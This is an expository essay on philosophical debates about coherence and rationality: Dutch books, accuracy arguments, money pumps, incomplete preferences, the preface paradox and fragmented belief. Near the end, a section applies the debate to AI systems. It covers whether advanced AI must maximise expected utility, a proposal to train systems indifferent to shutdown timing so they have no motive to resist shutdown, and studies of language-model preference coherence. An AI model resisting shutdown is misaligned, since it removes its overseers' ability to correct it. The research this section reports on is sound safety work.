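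Kiesewetter appeals to wasted effort instead. As long as the man intends to shop but not to cycle, he risks pointless activity, such as writing a shopping list or deliberating about what to buy. He therefore has a reason to decide either to cycle or to drop the plan. This is sensible advice, but if the man is dozing on the sofa and will do nothing about the trip either way, he has no effort to waste. Kiesewetter accepts that means-end incoherence isn't irrational in some exceptional cases. Worsnip objects that this makes the theory disjointed, because it explains most incoherence by a fault in a single attitude, but means-end incoherence by a practical reason against a combination of attitudes.

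Worsnip also argues that an example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya is a problem for Kiesewetter. A smoker can't get rid of his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do it. Kiesewetter says that the smoker still ought not to intend to buy them. He also holds that a person ought to do something only if he can do it, so he can't say that the smoker ought to give up the intention to smoke. It follows that the smoker ought to be incoherent. A defender of the theory could reply that the smoker's reasons don't support the intention to smoke, whether or not he can give it up, but would then have to separate what a person's reasons support from what he ought to do.

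### Credences of 0.61 and 0.40

The other counterexample is about degrees of confidence. Suppose someone's evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain tomorrow. Then it permits a credence of either 0.40 or 0.39 that it won't. Only two of the four possible combinations add up to 1.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
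| 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Someone with credences of 0.61 and 0.40 is incoherent, although her evidence permits each credence.

One reply is that evidence always permits only one credence. If so, at least one of her two credences lacks support, and the counterexample fails. But it is hard to believe that a few clouds and a forecast settle whether she should be 60 or 61 percent confident. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence is ever this exact, and Worsnip points out that Kiesewetter's theory relies on an answer that Kiesewetter's book hardly defends.

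More plausibly, vague evidence calls for an imprecise credence, such as the whole range from 0.60 to 0.61, in which case 0.61 and 0.40 are both too precise. But the same problem can arise for ranges. If the evidence permits either the range from 0.60 to 0.61 or the slightly wider one from 0.59 to 0.62 for rain, she can choose the narrow range for rain and 0.38 to 0.41, which matches the wide range, for no rain. To rule this out, the evidence would have to permit exactly one range, which is no more plausible than that it permits exactly one number.

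Lord has suggested that credences, like intentions, can change a person's reasons. This is less convincing for credences than it was for the intention to go shopping, because the man's decision to go settles something about what he will do. The woman learns nothing new about the weather by becoming 61 percent confident of rain.

Worsnip describes a similar case involving preferences. A restaurant has three dishes, each delicious in its own way, and a diner's reasons permit him to prefer either of any two. He can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without any single preference being a mistake. Kiesewetter replies that such preferences usually come with judgments about which dish is better, and that no evidence could support judging A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. He is willing to say that a diner who makes no such judgments and doesn't act on the cycle isn't irrational.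 He argues that we can reject a weak intuition for the sake of an attractive theory, and that Worsnip does the same when he considers denying that akrasia is irrational. This is a fair reply about the diner, but it is harder to defend for the credences, because the rule that they must add up to 1 is one of the least controversial requirements of coherence.

Even when incoherence guarantees a mistake, this may not be what makes it irrational. Suppose a woman's beliefs imply, by a long and obscure argument, that she ought to do something she doesn't intend. Her attitudes guarantee a mistake, but she isn't irrational in the way an akratic person is. A review in *Mind* of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* makes this objection. It adds that Kiesewetter can't avoid the problem by restricting his theory to obvious guarantees, since it takes careful philosophy to show that ordinary incoherence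 guarantees a mistake at all. The reviewer suggests that perhaps he should stop saying that people are irrational because they are incoherent.

### What the two camps disagree about

Worsnip grants Kolodny that people don't weigh coherence against the evidence when they decide what to believe. He thinks coherence matters earlier, when they settle which combinations of attitudes to consider, because incoherence is a reason to treat a combination as off-limits. In the example about the economy, the woman never considers believing both that it will shrink and that it won't.

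The proposal also avoids Kolodny's other arguments. The man who believes he should eat the car doesn't gain a reason to intend to eat it, because incoherence only gives him reasons about how to deliberate. And Worsnip agrees with Prichard that some reasons aren't based on anything further.

Brown objects that answering Kolodny isn't enough to show that Worsnip's proposal is true, and that Worsnip offers no independent support for it. Brown also thinks the proposal undermines the main motive for believing that people have reasons to be coherent. When we call Ravi irrational, we seem to be telling him to change his beliefs, but on Worsnip's proposal his incoherence gives him no reason to change them. Kiesewetter and Lord could also explain the same habit of deliberation more simply, by saying that people should ignore incoherent combinations because any such combination includes an attitude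 they shouldn't have. Way finds this explanation more natural, but he doubts that every incoherent combination includes such an attitude.

Both camps would advise Ravi to look at the reasons for and against taxation and drop whichever belief they don't support. They disagree about people whose attitudes are each acceptable on their own, like the man who intends to shop but not to cycle. Worsnip thinks the man has made a mistake even if his reasons permit each attitude. A philosopher who holds that only reasons matter has to find a further reason against the combination or accept that the man has made no mistake. The replies about intentions and wasted effort make this philosopher's position defensible for most shopping trips. For the credences, the position depends on the doubtful claim that evidence never permits more than one level of confidence.

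## The view that incoherence is costly

The woman who is 61 percent confident that it will rain and 40 percent confident that it won't can lose money whether or not it rains. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth $61 to her, and a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry is worth $40. She would therefore pay $101 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly $100. The view that incoherence is costly holds that losses like this explain what is wrong with her credences, even if her evidence permits each of them. The view rests on three arguments, about bets, accuracy and trades.

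### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 in some claim and also 0.6 in its negation. A bookmaker sells him two tickets for $60 each, one that pays $100 if the claim is true and one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so he pays $120, gets back $100, and loses $20. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to him but together lose money whatever happens. If his credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy tickets from him instead. With credences of 0.3 and 0.5, he would sell the pair for $80 and owe $100.

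With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, he would pay $100 and get $100 back. In general, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against someone exactly when that person's credences break the rules of probability. If coherent people could be exploited in the same way, the loss would be no evidence against incoherence.

A similar argument supports conditionalization. If a bookmaker knows that someone will update her credences by a different rule, he can guarantee himself a profit by selling her some bets now and others after she gets the evidence. So if arguments from cost work, they support more of standard decision theory than Worsnip's account of incoherence does.

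The obvious reply is that people can refuse to bet. Someone who never gambles loses nothing by having credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Someone who does bet could pay $60 for one ticket and then offer only $40 for the other, because he can see that the two together are worth $100.

The philosopher David Lewis, who devised the argument for conditionalization, agreed that people can refuse to deal with cunning bookmakers, and added that such bookmakers are rare. He thought the loss mattered only because it reveals an inconsistency. Owning both tickets amounts to owning $100. The man values them at $100 when he considers them together and at $120 when he prices them separately, so he has two opinions about the value of the same thing.

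Lewis's reply makes it irrelevant whether anyone ever bets, but it also changes what the argument supports. If the loss only reveals a fault, the fault must be something other than the loss. Broome and Worsnip could accept everything Lewis says, since they already hold that inconsistent opinions are irrational. The argument still doesn't identify any harm that inconsistency will do to someone who doesn't see why it matters.

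### Inaccuracy

A person who refuses to bet can still have inaccurate credences. One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the person's credence in each statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
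|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6, whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance. If we plot the credence in the claim on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other, the truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between those points. The Brier score is the squared distance from the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, anyone off the line can get closer to both ends by moving to the nearest point on it. Someone on the line can't get closer to one end without moving away from the other.

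The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this result, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used the idea to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. The argument also applies to the woman with credences of 0.61 and 0.40. She would do better with 0.605 and 0.395 whatever the weather, though only by 0.00005.

The result depends on squaring the differences. If we add them up without squaring, 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 either way, as do 0.5 and 0.5. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reject this simpler measure because it rewards exaggeration. Under it, someone who is 60 percent confident of rain gets her best expected score by claiming to be certain, while under the Brier score she gets it by reporting 0.6. Still, the argument depends on a view about what accuracy is as well as on the mathematics.

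The accuracy argument is also a poor guide to what to change. Suppose the claim is that a coin will land heads, and the man knows that this coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The credences sure to score better than his are 0.5 and 0.5, but his evidence rules them out. He should have 0.6 and 0.4, which will score worse than his present credences if the coin lands tails. The argument can show that something is wrong without identifying the mistake, and the observer who hears Ravi's views on tax is in the same position.

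### The money pump

The shopper with the Christmas ornaments prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose she owns box 1. She pays a dealer a dollar to swap it for box 3, another dollar to swap box 3 for box 2, and a third to swap box 2 for box 1. She now has box 1 again but is three dollars poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

In the first published example, from 1955, the dealer is a university dean. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 to move up one rank, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back to his original offer and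 has lost $60.

These victims never look ahead. If the shopper knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept that one, since she prefers box 1 to box 2. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with box 1 again. She prefers box 3 to box 1, so she will refuse the second offer and stop after one swap, having paid a dollar for a box she likes better. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and designs a different pump to answer it. Gustafsson's own answer is to ask for the money first:

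1. The dealer asks for a dollar to go away. If the shopper pays, she keeps box 1.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap box 1 for box 2 at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap box 1 for box 3 at no charge, and then leaves.

The shopper again reasons backward from the last offer. She would accept it, because she prefers box 3 to box 1. The second offer is therefore a choice between box 2 and box 3, and she would take box 2. So if she refuses to pay now, she will end up with box 2. She pays as long as she prefers box 1 to box 2 by more than a dollar. Yet she could have kept box 1 for nothing by refusing three times. By adding more rounds, Gustafsson raises the total she pays to over a million dollars.

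### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson is unusually explicit about his assumptions. The main ones are:

- The agent knows all the offers in advance. Losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational.
- If she prefers one thing to another, she would pay at least a little to get it.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, and not on those she has already passed up.
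- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Given the last assumption, it doesn't matter how rare such dealers are. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. For him, as for Lewis, the loss is a sign of irrationality, and losing a dollar is as good a sign as losing a million. People who object to incoherence only because of its bad practical effects can't use his argument without also showing that people with cyclic preferences often meet someone who can exploit them.

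Gustafsson also needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. Suppose a man would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He may feel that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If so, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences only appear cyclic. The shopper could similarly say that "box 1 when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from box 1. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. This is sensible, but it means we need a view about what people may reasonably care about before we can tell whether their preferences are cyclic.

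Some critics think the argument would prove everyone irrational. In one example, a dealer makes a man an endless series of offers, each adding to his money, but takes it all back and fines him if he never stops accepting. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and so to pay the fine. Gustafsson replies that people who look ahead can't be required to accept every offer, because they would then foresee the fine and refuse the first one.

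### Sticking to a plan

The shopper can also decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to her decision, which leaves her with box 1 and all her money. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

Gustafsson considers the last offer, when the agent can swap box 1 for box 3. If she still prefers box 3, she has to act against that preference to keep to her plan. If making the plan changed her preferences and she now prefers box 1, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, as the argument recommends. Or she may care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons for the plan no longer apply, much like sitting through a bad film because you have paid for the ticket.

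The first of these replies assumes that only the options still open matter, and a resolute shopper rejects that assumption. She can also point out that she still has her dollar, unlike the shopper who followed Gustafsson's reasoning. Anyone who thinks incoherence is bad because it costs money will therefore find it hard to criticise her.

Looking ahead and sticking to a plan both take time, so some philosophers have tried to build a money pump that works at a single moment. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that this version is no improvement because parallel objections apply.

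### The axioms of expected utility

An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though it gave each outcome a number, multiplied that number by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each option, and chose the option with the highest total. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to show that rational preferences must have this structure. He defends four axioms that together imply it:

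- **Completeness**: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity**: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence**: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to a gamble on B when both gambles have the same odds and the same alternative prize.
- **Continuity**: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

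The money pump for independence illustrates how these arguments work. Many people would prefer $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they would prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now they might get nothing either way. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to each option, so these preferences violate independence.

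Suppose a woman with these preferences holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million. To get the money, she must win a draw, which has a two-in-three chance, and then a coin toss. A dealer asks for $10 to go away. If she refuses and wins the draw, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than paying $10 and keeping her gamble. So she pays, although she could have kept her gamble for free by refusing both the payment and the later offer.

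Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is weaker. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to accept any risk of death to get the second bar. She would pay a fixed sum to remove even the tiniest risk, so a dealer could take her money in return for almost nothing. This is not quite a money pump, because she does get something for her money.

The arguments also depend on one another. Those for transitivity, the full version of independence, and continuity all assume completeness. The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't, so it applies to the shopper whether or not the shopper's preferences are complete.

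### Gaps between options

Completeness is the axiom people most often reject, partly because some values seem too different to compare. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Like the woman who couldn't rank the pyramids against the panda, she has a gap in her preferences.

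Call the egg with the dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If she starts with A+, she may swap it for B, and then B for A, and so lose a dollar without ever acting against a preference. But nothing forces her to make both swaps. She may stop after the first, in which case the dealer has only traded his album for an egg and a dollar.

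Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that does force her to pay. She starts with the egg:

1. The dealer asks for $1 to go away.
2. If she refuses, he asks for $2 to go away.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her the album for the egg.
4. If she refuses that too, he offers her the album for the egg and a dollar, and then leaves.

At the last offer she has no preference, so she might do either. At the third she should take the album, because going on might leave her with the album but a dollar poorer, and can't get her anything she likes better. So at the second offer she is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might choose either. At the first offer, going on might leave her with the egg minus $2, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. If she is cautious, she pays the dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free.

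Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, the woman who gave up A+ for B in the simple trade will keep B and refuse A. The policy also stops Gustafsson's pump. By the last offer she has already turned down the album, so she refuses the album minus a dollar and keeps the egg. Refusing to pay can therefore leave her only with the egg or the album, and neither is worse than the egg minus a dollar.

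Thornley also argues that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they foresee the trades. Suppose an agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could force the agent to act against its preferences only if B were ruled out for being worse than A, and the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then C would be worse than A as well, so an agent that foresaw the choice would not have turned down A.

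Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, on which people follow their plans unless they prefer not to. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but denies that it does. When the last offer comes, the free album is gone, and he sees no reason why having refused it should still matter. This objection is weaker here than it was against the resolute shopper, who had to override a preference to keep to her plan. An agent with a gap has no preference to override. If nothing favours either option, choosing by what you turned down earlier is at least as good as tossing a coin.

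### Whether there are coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley uses this policy against a claim that writers on AI safety had repeated for years. They said certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but their theorem does not address exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Dutch book theorems restrict credences, not preferences. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with exploitation, but they rest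 on assumptions that an agent like Thornley's can reject.

One commenter on the post calls its title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. This dispute is mostly about words, since Thornley accepts the theorems and denies only that they imply what people have concluded from them. The commenter also raises a fairer challenge by asking for a realistic case in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences.

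Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, go further and argue that such a system would have a motive to fill its gaps. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only when both prefer the new one. These are their utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

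As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni. Suppose John agrees to allow the first change with some probability, and David agrees to allow the second with another. If they choose the probabilities well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both are better off, and when they give up their vetoes, the pair has complete preferences.

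Thornley replied that agents who foresee the offers don't need a contract, because they can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni and keep the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley responded that probabilities are enough, because an agent can treat a swap as a gamble on what it might lead to. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that the friends in their example, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Their argument works best where a designer, or a process like evolution, shapes the preferences of a shortsighted agent in advance.

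But it isn't obvious how an agent with gaps should compare gambles. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two reasonable-sounding principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The first is that you must prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. The second is that you needn't disprefer a gamble that is certain not to give you an outcome you disprefer. Suppose one ticket gives the egg and a dollar on heads and the album and a dollar on tails, while another gives the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first principle requires the woman to prefer the ticket with the dollars. The second permits her not to, because however the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two tickets give her.

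Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule much like Thornley's protects agents with preference gaps even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen also argues that such an agent won't gradually fill its gaps as it makes more choices, provided it knows which choices it may face. Otherwise, gaps can close only when new options appear, and he proves a limit on how many can close.

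In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that once an agent picks a plan and follows it, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent that picks B from a set containing A, A+ and B may pick A+ the next time it faces the same set, so it has no settled preference for B. Both points seem right. If a mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will go to the hay this time, but not what it will choose tomorrow.

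### What follows for AI systems

This dispute began in 2008, when Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would accept trades that were certain to leave them worse off. Harris's *Summary* of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* lists three claims that would make such systems predictable: they will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. Thornley's policy and Petersen's proofs undermine the second claim, since a system with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation too. Developers or training might still produce systems with complete preferences, perhaps for the reasons Wentworth and Lorell give, but the threat of exploitation doesn't guarantee it. Thornley hopes to use this by training AI systems to have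 no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no motive to resist shutdown.

The evidence on how coherent language models' preferences are is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger models had more transitive and more complete preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking for each of seven models on each of four topics. These rankings predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices, though the study also reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the options step by step and found models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied six models' judgments of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels,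 and found that no single utility function fitted them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, showed that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain the cycles in the choices of seven open-weight models. For example, one model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. These findings are compatible, because one ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if the exceptions form a pattern.

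## The view that inconsistent beliefs can be rational

In 1964 a graduate student named David Makinson came across a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author presumably believed every statement in it, yet admitted in the preface that it must still contain errors. Makinson argued in a short note published the next year that such an author is rational, despite knowingly holding beliefs that can't all be true. Philosophers now call this puzzle the preface paradox.

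### The preface and the lottery

Suppose a historian's book contains 300 claims. She is 99 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent, so a mistake in one wouldn't make a mistake in another more likely. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and she should expect about three mistakes. She seems right to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false, even though these 301 beliefs are inconsistent.

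Yet her credences, 0.99 in each claim and about 0.95 that at least one is false, obey the rules of probability. So no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her, and no other credences are sure to be more accurate than hers.

Henry Kyburg had already published a similar puzzle in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket, but one ticket is certain to win. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) notes that we can't blame the preface paradox on the vagueness of everyday talk about belief, because the lottery raises a similar problem with exact probabilities. He also notes that the preface paradox arises without any numbers, so the lottery paradox isn't due to some peculiarity of probabilities.

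Neither the historian nor the ticket holder believes an outright contradiction yet. That would require agglomeration again, this time for beliefs instead of obligations. Using it, the historian would move from believing each of her first two claims to believing that both are true, then that the first three are, and eventually that the whole book is correct, which contradicts her preface. But her confidence should drop a little at each step, to 98 percent for two claims, 90 percent for ten, and just under 50 percent for 69. Kyburg thought agglomeration was the mistake and called the insistence on it "conjunctivitis".

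If the historian gives up agglomeration, she can avoid believing that the whole book is correct, but her 301 beliefs still can't all be true. So this solution also requires accepting that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

She could try to make her beliefs consistent by deleting the admission from her preface, but then she would be claiming an accuracy that long books don't have. If she instead deleted claims until she was 95 percent sure that no mistakes remained, only five claims would be left. She could also keep checking, but to be 95 percent sure of the whole book she would have to be about 99.98 percent sure of each claim. Makinson recommends checking for as long as the improvement is worth the time and effort. After that, she should publish the book and accept the inconsistency.

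### What the historian believes

Giving up agglomeration is easy for philosophers who hold the Lockean view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. If the threshold is 95 percent, the historian believes each claim and (barely) believes that there is a mistake, but doesn't believe that the whole book is correct. With a higher threshold, the same inconsistency would arise for a longer book or a larger lottery. David Christensen also gives up agglomeration. He thinks logic constrains people's credences, through the rules of probability, but doesn't require their beliefs to be consistent.

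The Lockean view has odd consequences in cases with only a few beliefs, though. Suppose a woman is 97 percent sure that her bus will be on time and, independently, 97 percent sure that the library will be open. She is then about 94 percent sure of both together, so with a threshold of 95 percent she believes each claim but not their conjunction. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that if the Lockean view were right, rational people who knowingly endorse combinations like this should be common. He thinks there are none. The best arguments that such people exist are indirect. The preface paradox suggests that agglomeration fails somewhere among the 300 claims, but it doesn't show where.

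This objection works better against the Lockean view than against the historian. If she is rational, agglomeration must fail at some step, but that step may be as hard to find as the grain of sugar that first makes coffee taste sweet.

Another response is to deny that the historian fully believes her claims. If belief requires a credence of 1, she doesn't believe any of them, and her inconsistency disappears. This is quite natural for the lottery, where many people would hesitate to say flatly that ticket 7 will lose, but less so for historians, who do say flatly that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Kyburg replied in 1963 that a standard this high would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Suspending judgment can also do practical harm. Makinson imagines watching a friend spend far too much on lottery tickets and saying nothing, in the faint hope that one will win.

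Worsnip (2016), in *Belief, Credence, and the Preface Paradox*, shows that the problem arises on any view, Lockean or not, that accepts very weak assumptions about how a rational person's beliefs and credences are related. This is plausible, because it's hard to see how the historian could rationally believe her whole book is correct while giving this a 5 percent chance. The only view that escapes his version of the problem is that belief is credence 1, which he rejects.

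A third option is that the historian faces a conflict between reasons and coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John MacFarlane holds that her evidence supports all 301 beliefs while structural rationality forbids the combination. Worsnip thinks coherence is a requirement in its own right, but he argues that her beliefs aren't structurally irrational. This fits his later test for incoherence, because she can be fully aware of all her beliefs, and of their inconsistency, without feeling any pressure to revise one.

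Allowing exceptions to consistency is a significant concession, because consistency looked like the clearest requirement of coherence. Philosophers who think that only reasons matter can easily explain the historian's case, since each of her beliefs has enough support. Worsnip needs another way to distinguish her from Ravi, whose two beliefs about taxation remain irrational.

### Arguments by contradiction

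We often try to change people's minds by showing that their beliefs are inconsistent. If the historian's beliefs are rational, this kind of argument seems to lose its force. When someone uses it on Ravi, he could dismiss it by saying that careful historians have inconsistent beliefs too.

Ravi has too few beliefs to use this excuse. Let a person's doubt about a statement be 1 minus her credence in it. The chance that at least one of several statements is false can't be greater than the sum of the doubts about them. If the statements are inconsistent, at least one must be false, so the doubts must add up to at least 1. Ravi has only two beliefs, so if his credences are coherent, his doubt about one of them must be at least 50 percent. Someone with three inconsistent beliefs must have a doubt of at least a third about one of them. The historian's doubts about her claims add up to 3, although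 none is larger than 1 percent. In the lottery, the doubts about the 1,000 tickets add up to exactly 1.

An argument by contradiction is powerful when it uses a few premises that people are confident about, but it is weak, and should be, when it needs hundreds of premises that are each slightly uncertain.

Makinson uses the same rule about doubts to defend limited use of agglomeration. Combining two claims that are each 99 percent likely gives a conclusion at least 98 percent likely, and combining ten gives one at least 90 percent likely. He calls agglomeration a "lossy" rule because each use can lose a little probability, much as compressing a digital image loses a little quality. Some other inferences can lose all of it in one step. For example, a bird probably flies, but learning that the bird is a penguin reduces that probability to zero.

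Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when it takes many beliefs to produce it and fixing it would have serious drawbacks. He admits there is no exact number of beliefs at which this becomes reasonable. Believing that each ticket will lose seems much less sensible in a lottery of a dozen tickets than in a large one.

### Limits of time and memory

The historian knows that her beliefs are inconsistent, but people are probably unaware of many of their inconsistencies. They have no hope of finding them all. One way to test a set of statements for consistency is to check every combination of truth and falsity for the basic claims in them. Ten basic claims have 1,024 combinations, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist for many sets of statements, but nobody knows one that is fast for all sets.

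Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a rational agent has to draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them, but not all. If people did none of this, we couldn't explain their actions by their beliefs, as we do when we say that a man went to the fridge because he wanted a beer and believed there was one inside. But a person who tried to remove every inconsistency would have no time to do anything else.

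In a book published the same year, Gilbert Harman advised against cluttering one's mind with trivial consequences, such as "the pharmacy closes at six or the moon is made of cheese." He thought it could also be reasonable to leave a known inconsistency alone for a while if you don't see how to fix it and have more urgent things to do. He took such points to show that logic has no special role in guiding reasoning, because it concerns what follows from what and not what to believe. Hartry Field defends a closer connection between logic and rationality in Field and Milne's *The Normative Role of Logic*. One candidate for this connection is the rule about doubts, under which someone who sees that two claims entail a third shouldn't doubt the third more than the other two combined. She can follow this rule without storing pointless beliefs.

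A defender of consistency can reply that limits like these only excuse inconsistency. We don't blame a pupil for failing to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, but her answer is still wrong. This reply works well for inconsistencies that nobody could be expected to find, but less well as advice about what people should do, because checking for inconsistencies takes time they could spend on something more useful.

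### Nassau Street and the railway

David Lewis once believed that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. On the train, he points along the tracks when asked which way is north. On Nassau Street, he points across the street. In both places he says the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to get from one to the other.

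In each situation, Lewis acted on a sensible map of Princeton, not as if the town had an impossible geometry, but the two maps disagreed. On one, the street and the tracks both ran north–south, and on the other they both ran east–west. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been fragmented, with a separate body of beliefs for each situation. Egan borrows a comparison from Seth Yalcin, who likens belief to an atlas instead of the traditional map by which we steer. The theory also explains why Lewis never inferred that penguins can fly. Neither map contains a contradiction, so even classical logic doesn't lead from either of them to an absurd conclusion.

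Fragmentation also explains some familiar failures of memory. In an example from *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019), Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. He has this information but can use it only in some situations. Elga and Rayo therefore describe people with "access tables", which list the information a person can use in each kind of situation. Jack's table implies that he could deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but couldn't greet her by name through her door.

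The same idea explains why it is hard to think of an English word ending in "mt". Most people who are stuck already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but they can't recall it from its last two letters.

Combined with what a person wants, an access table also predicts actions. Elga and Rayo imagine two witnesses to a crime who are each confident about the criminal's face, but in opposite ways:

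| Task | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a man from a line-up | Bearded | Beardless |
| Describing him to a sketch artist | Beardless | Bearded |

If we say only that each witness believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, we describe them identically and can't predict what either will do. Calling them unsure would be worse, since neither ever hesitates.

People can also fail to use beliefs that are consistent. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, so he went upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. When the computer didn't turn on, he felt foolish, because he knew that computers need electricity. Different beliefs can also guide a person's behaviour at the same moment. In another of Egan's examples, someone plays expert chess while giving other players sincere but terrible advice, so the theory has to assign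 beliefs to tasks as well as to times and places.

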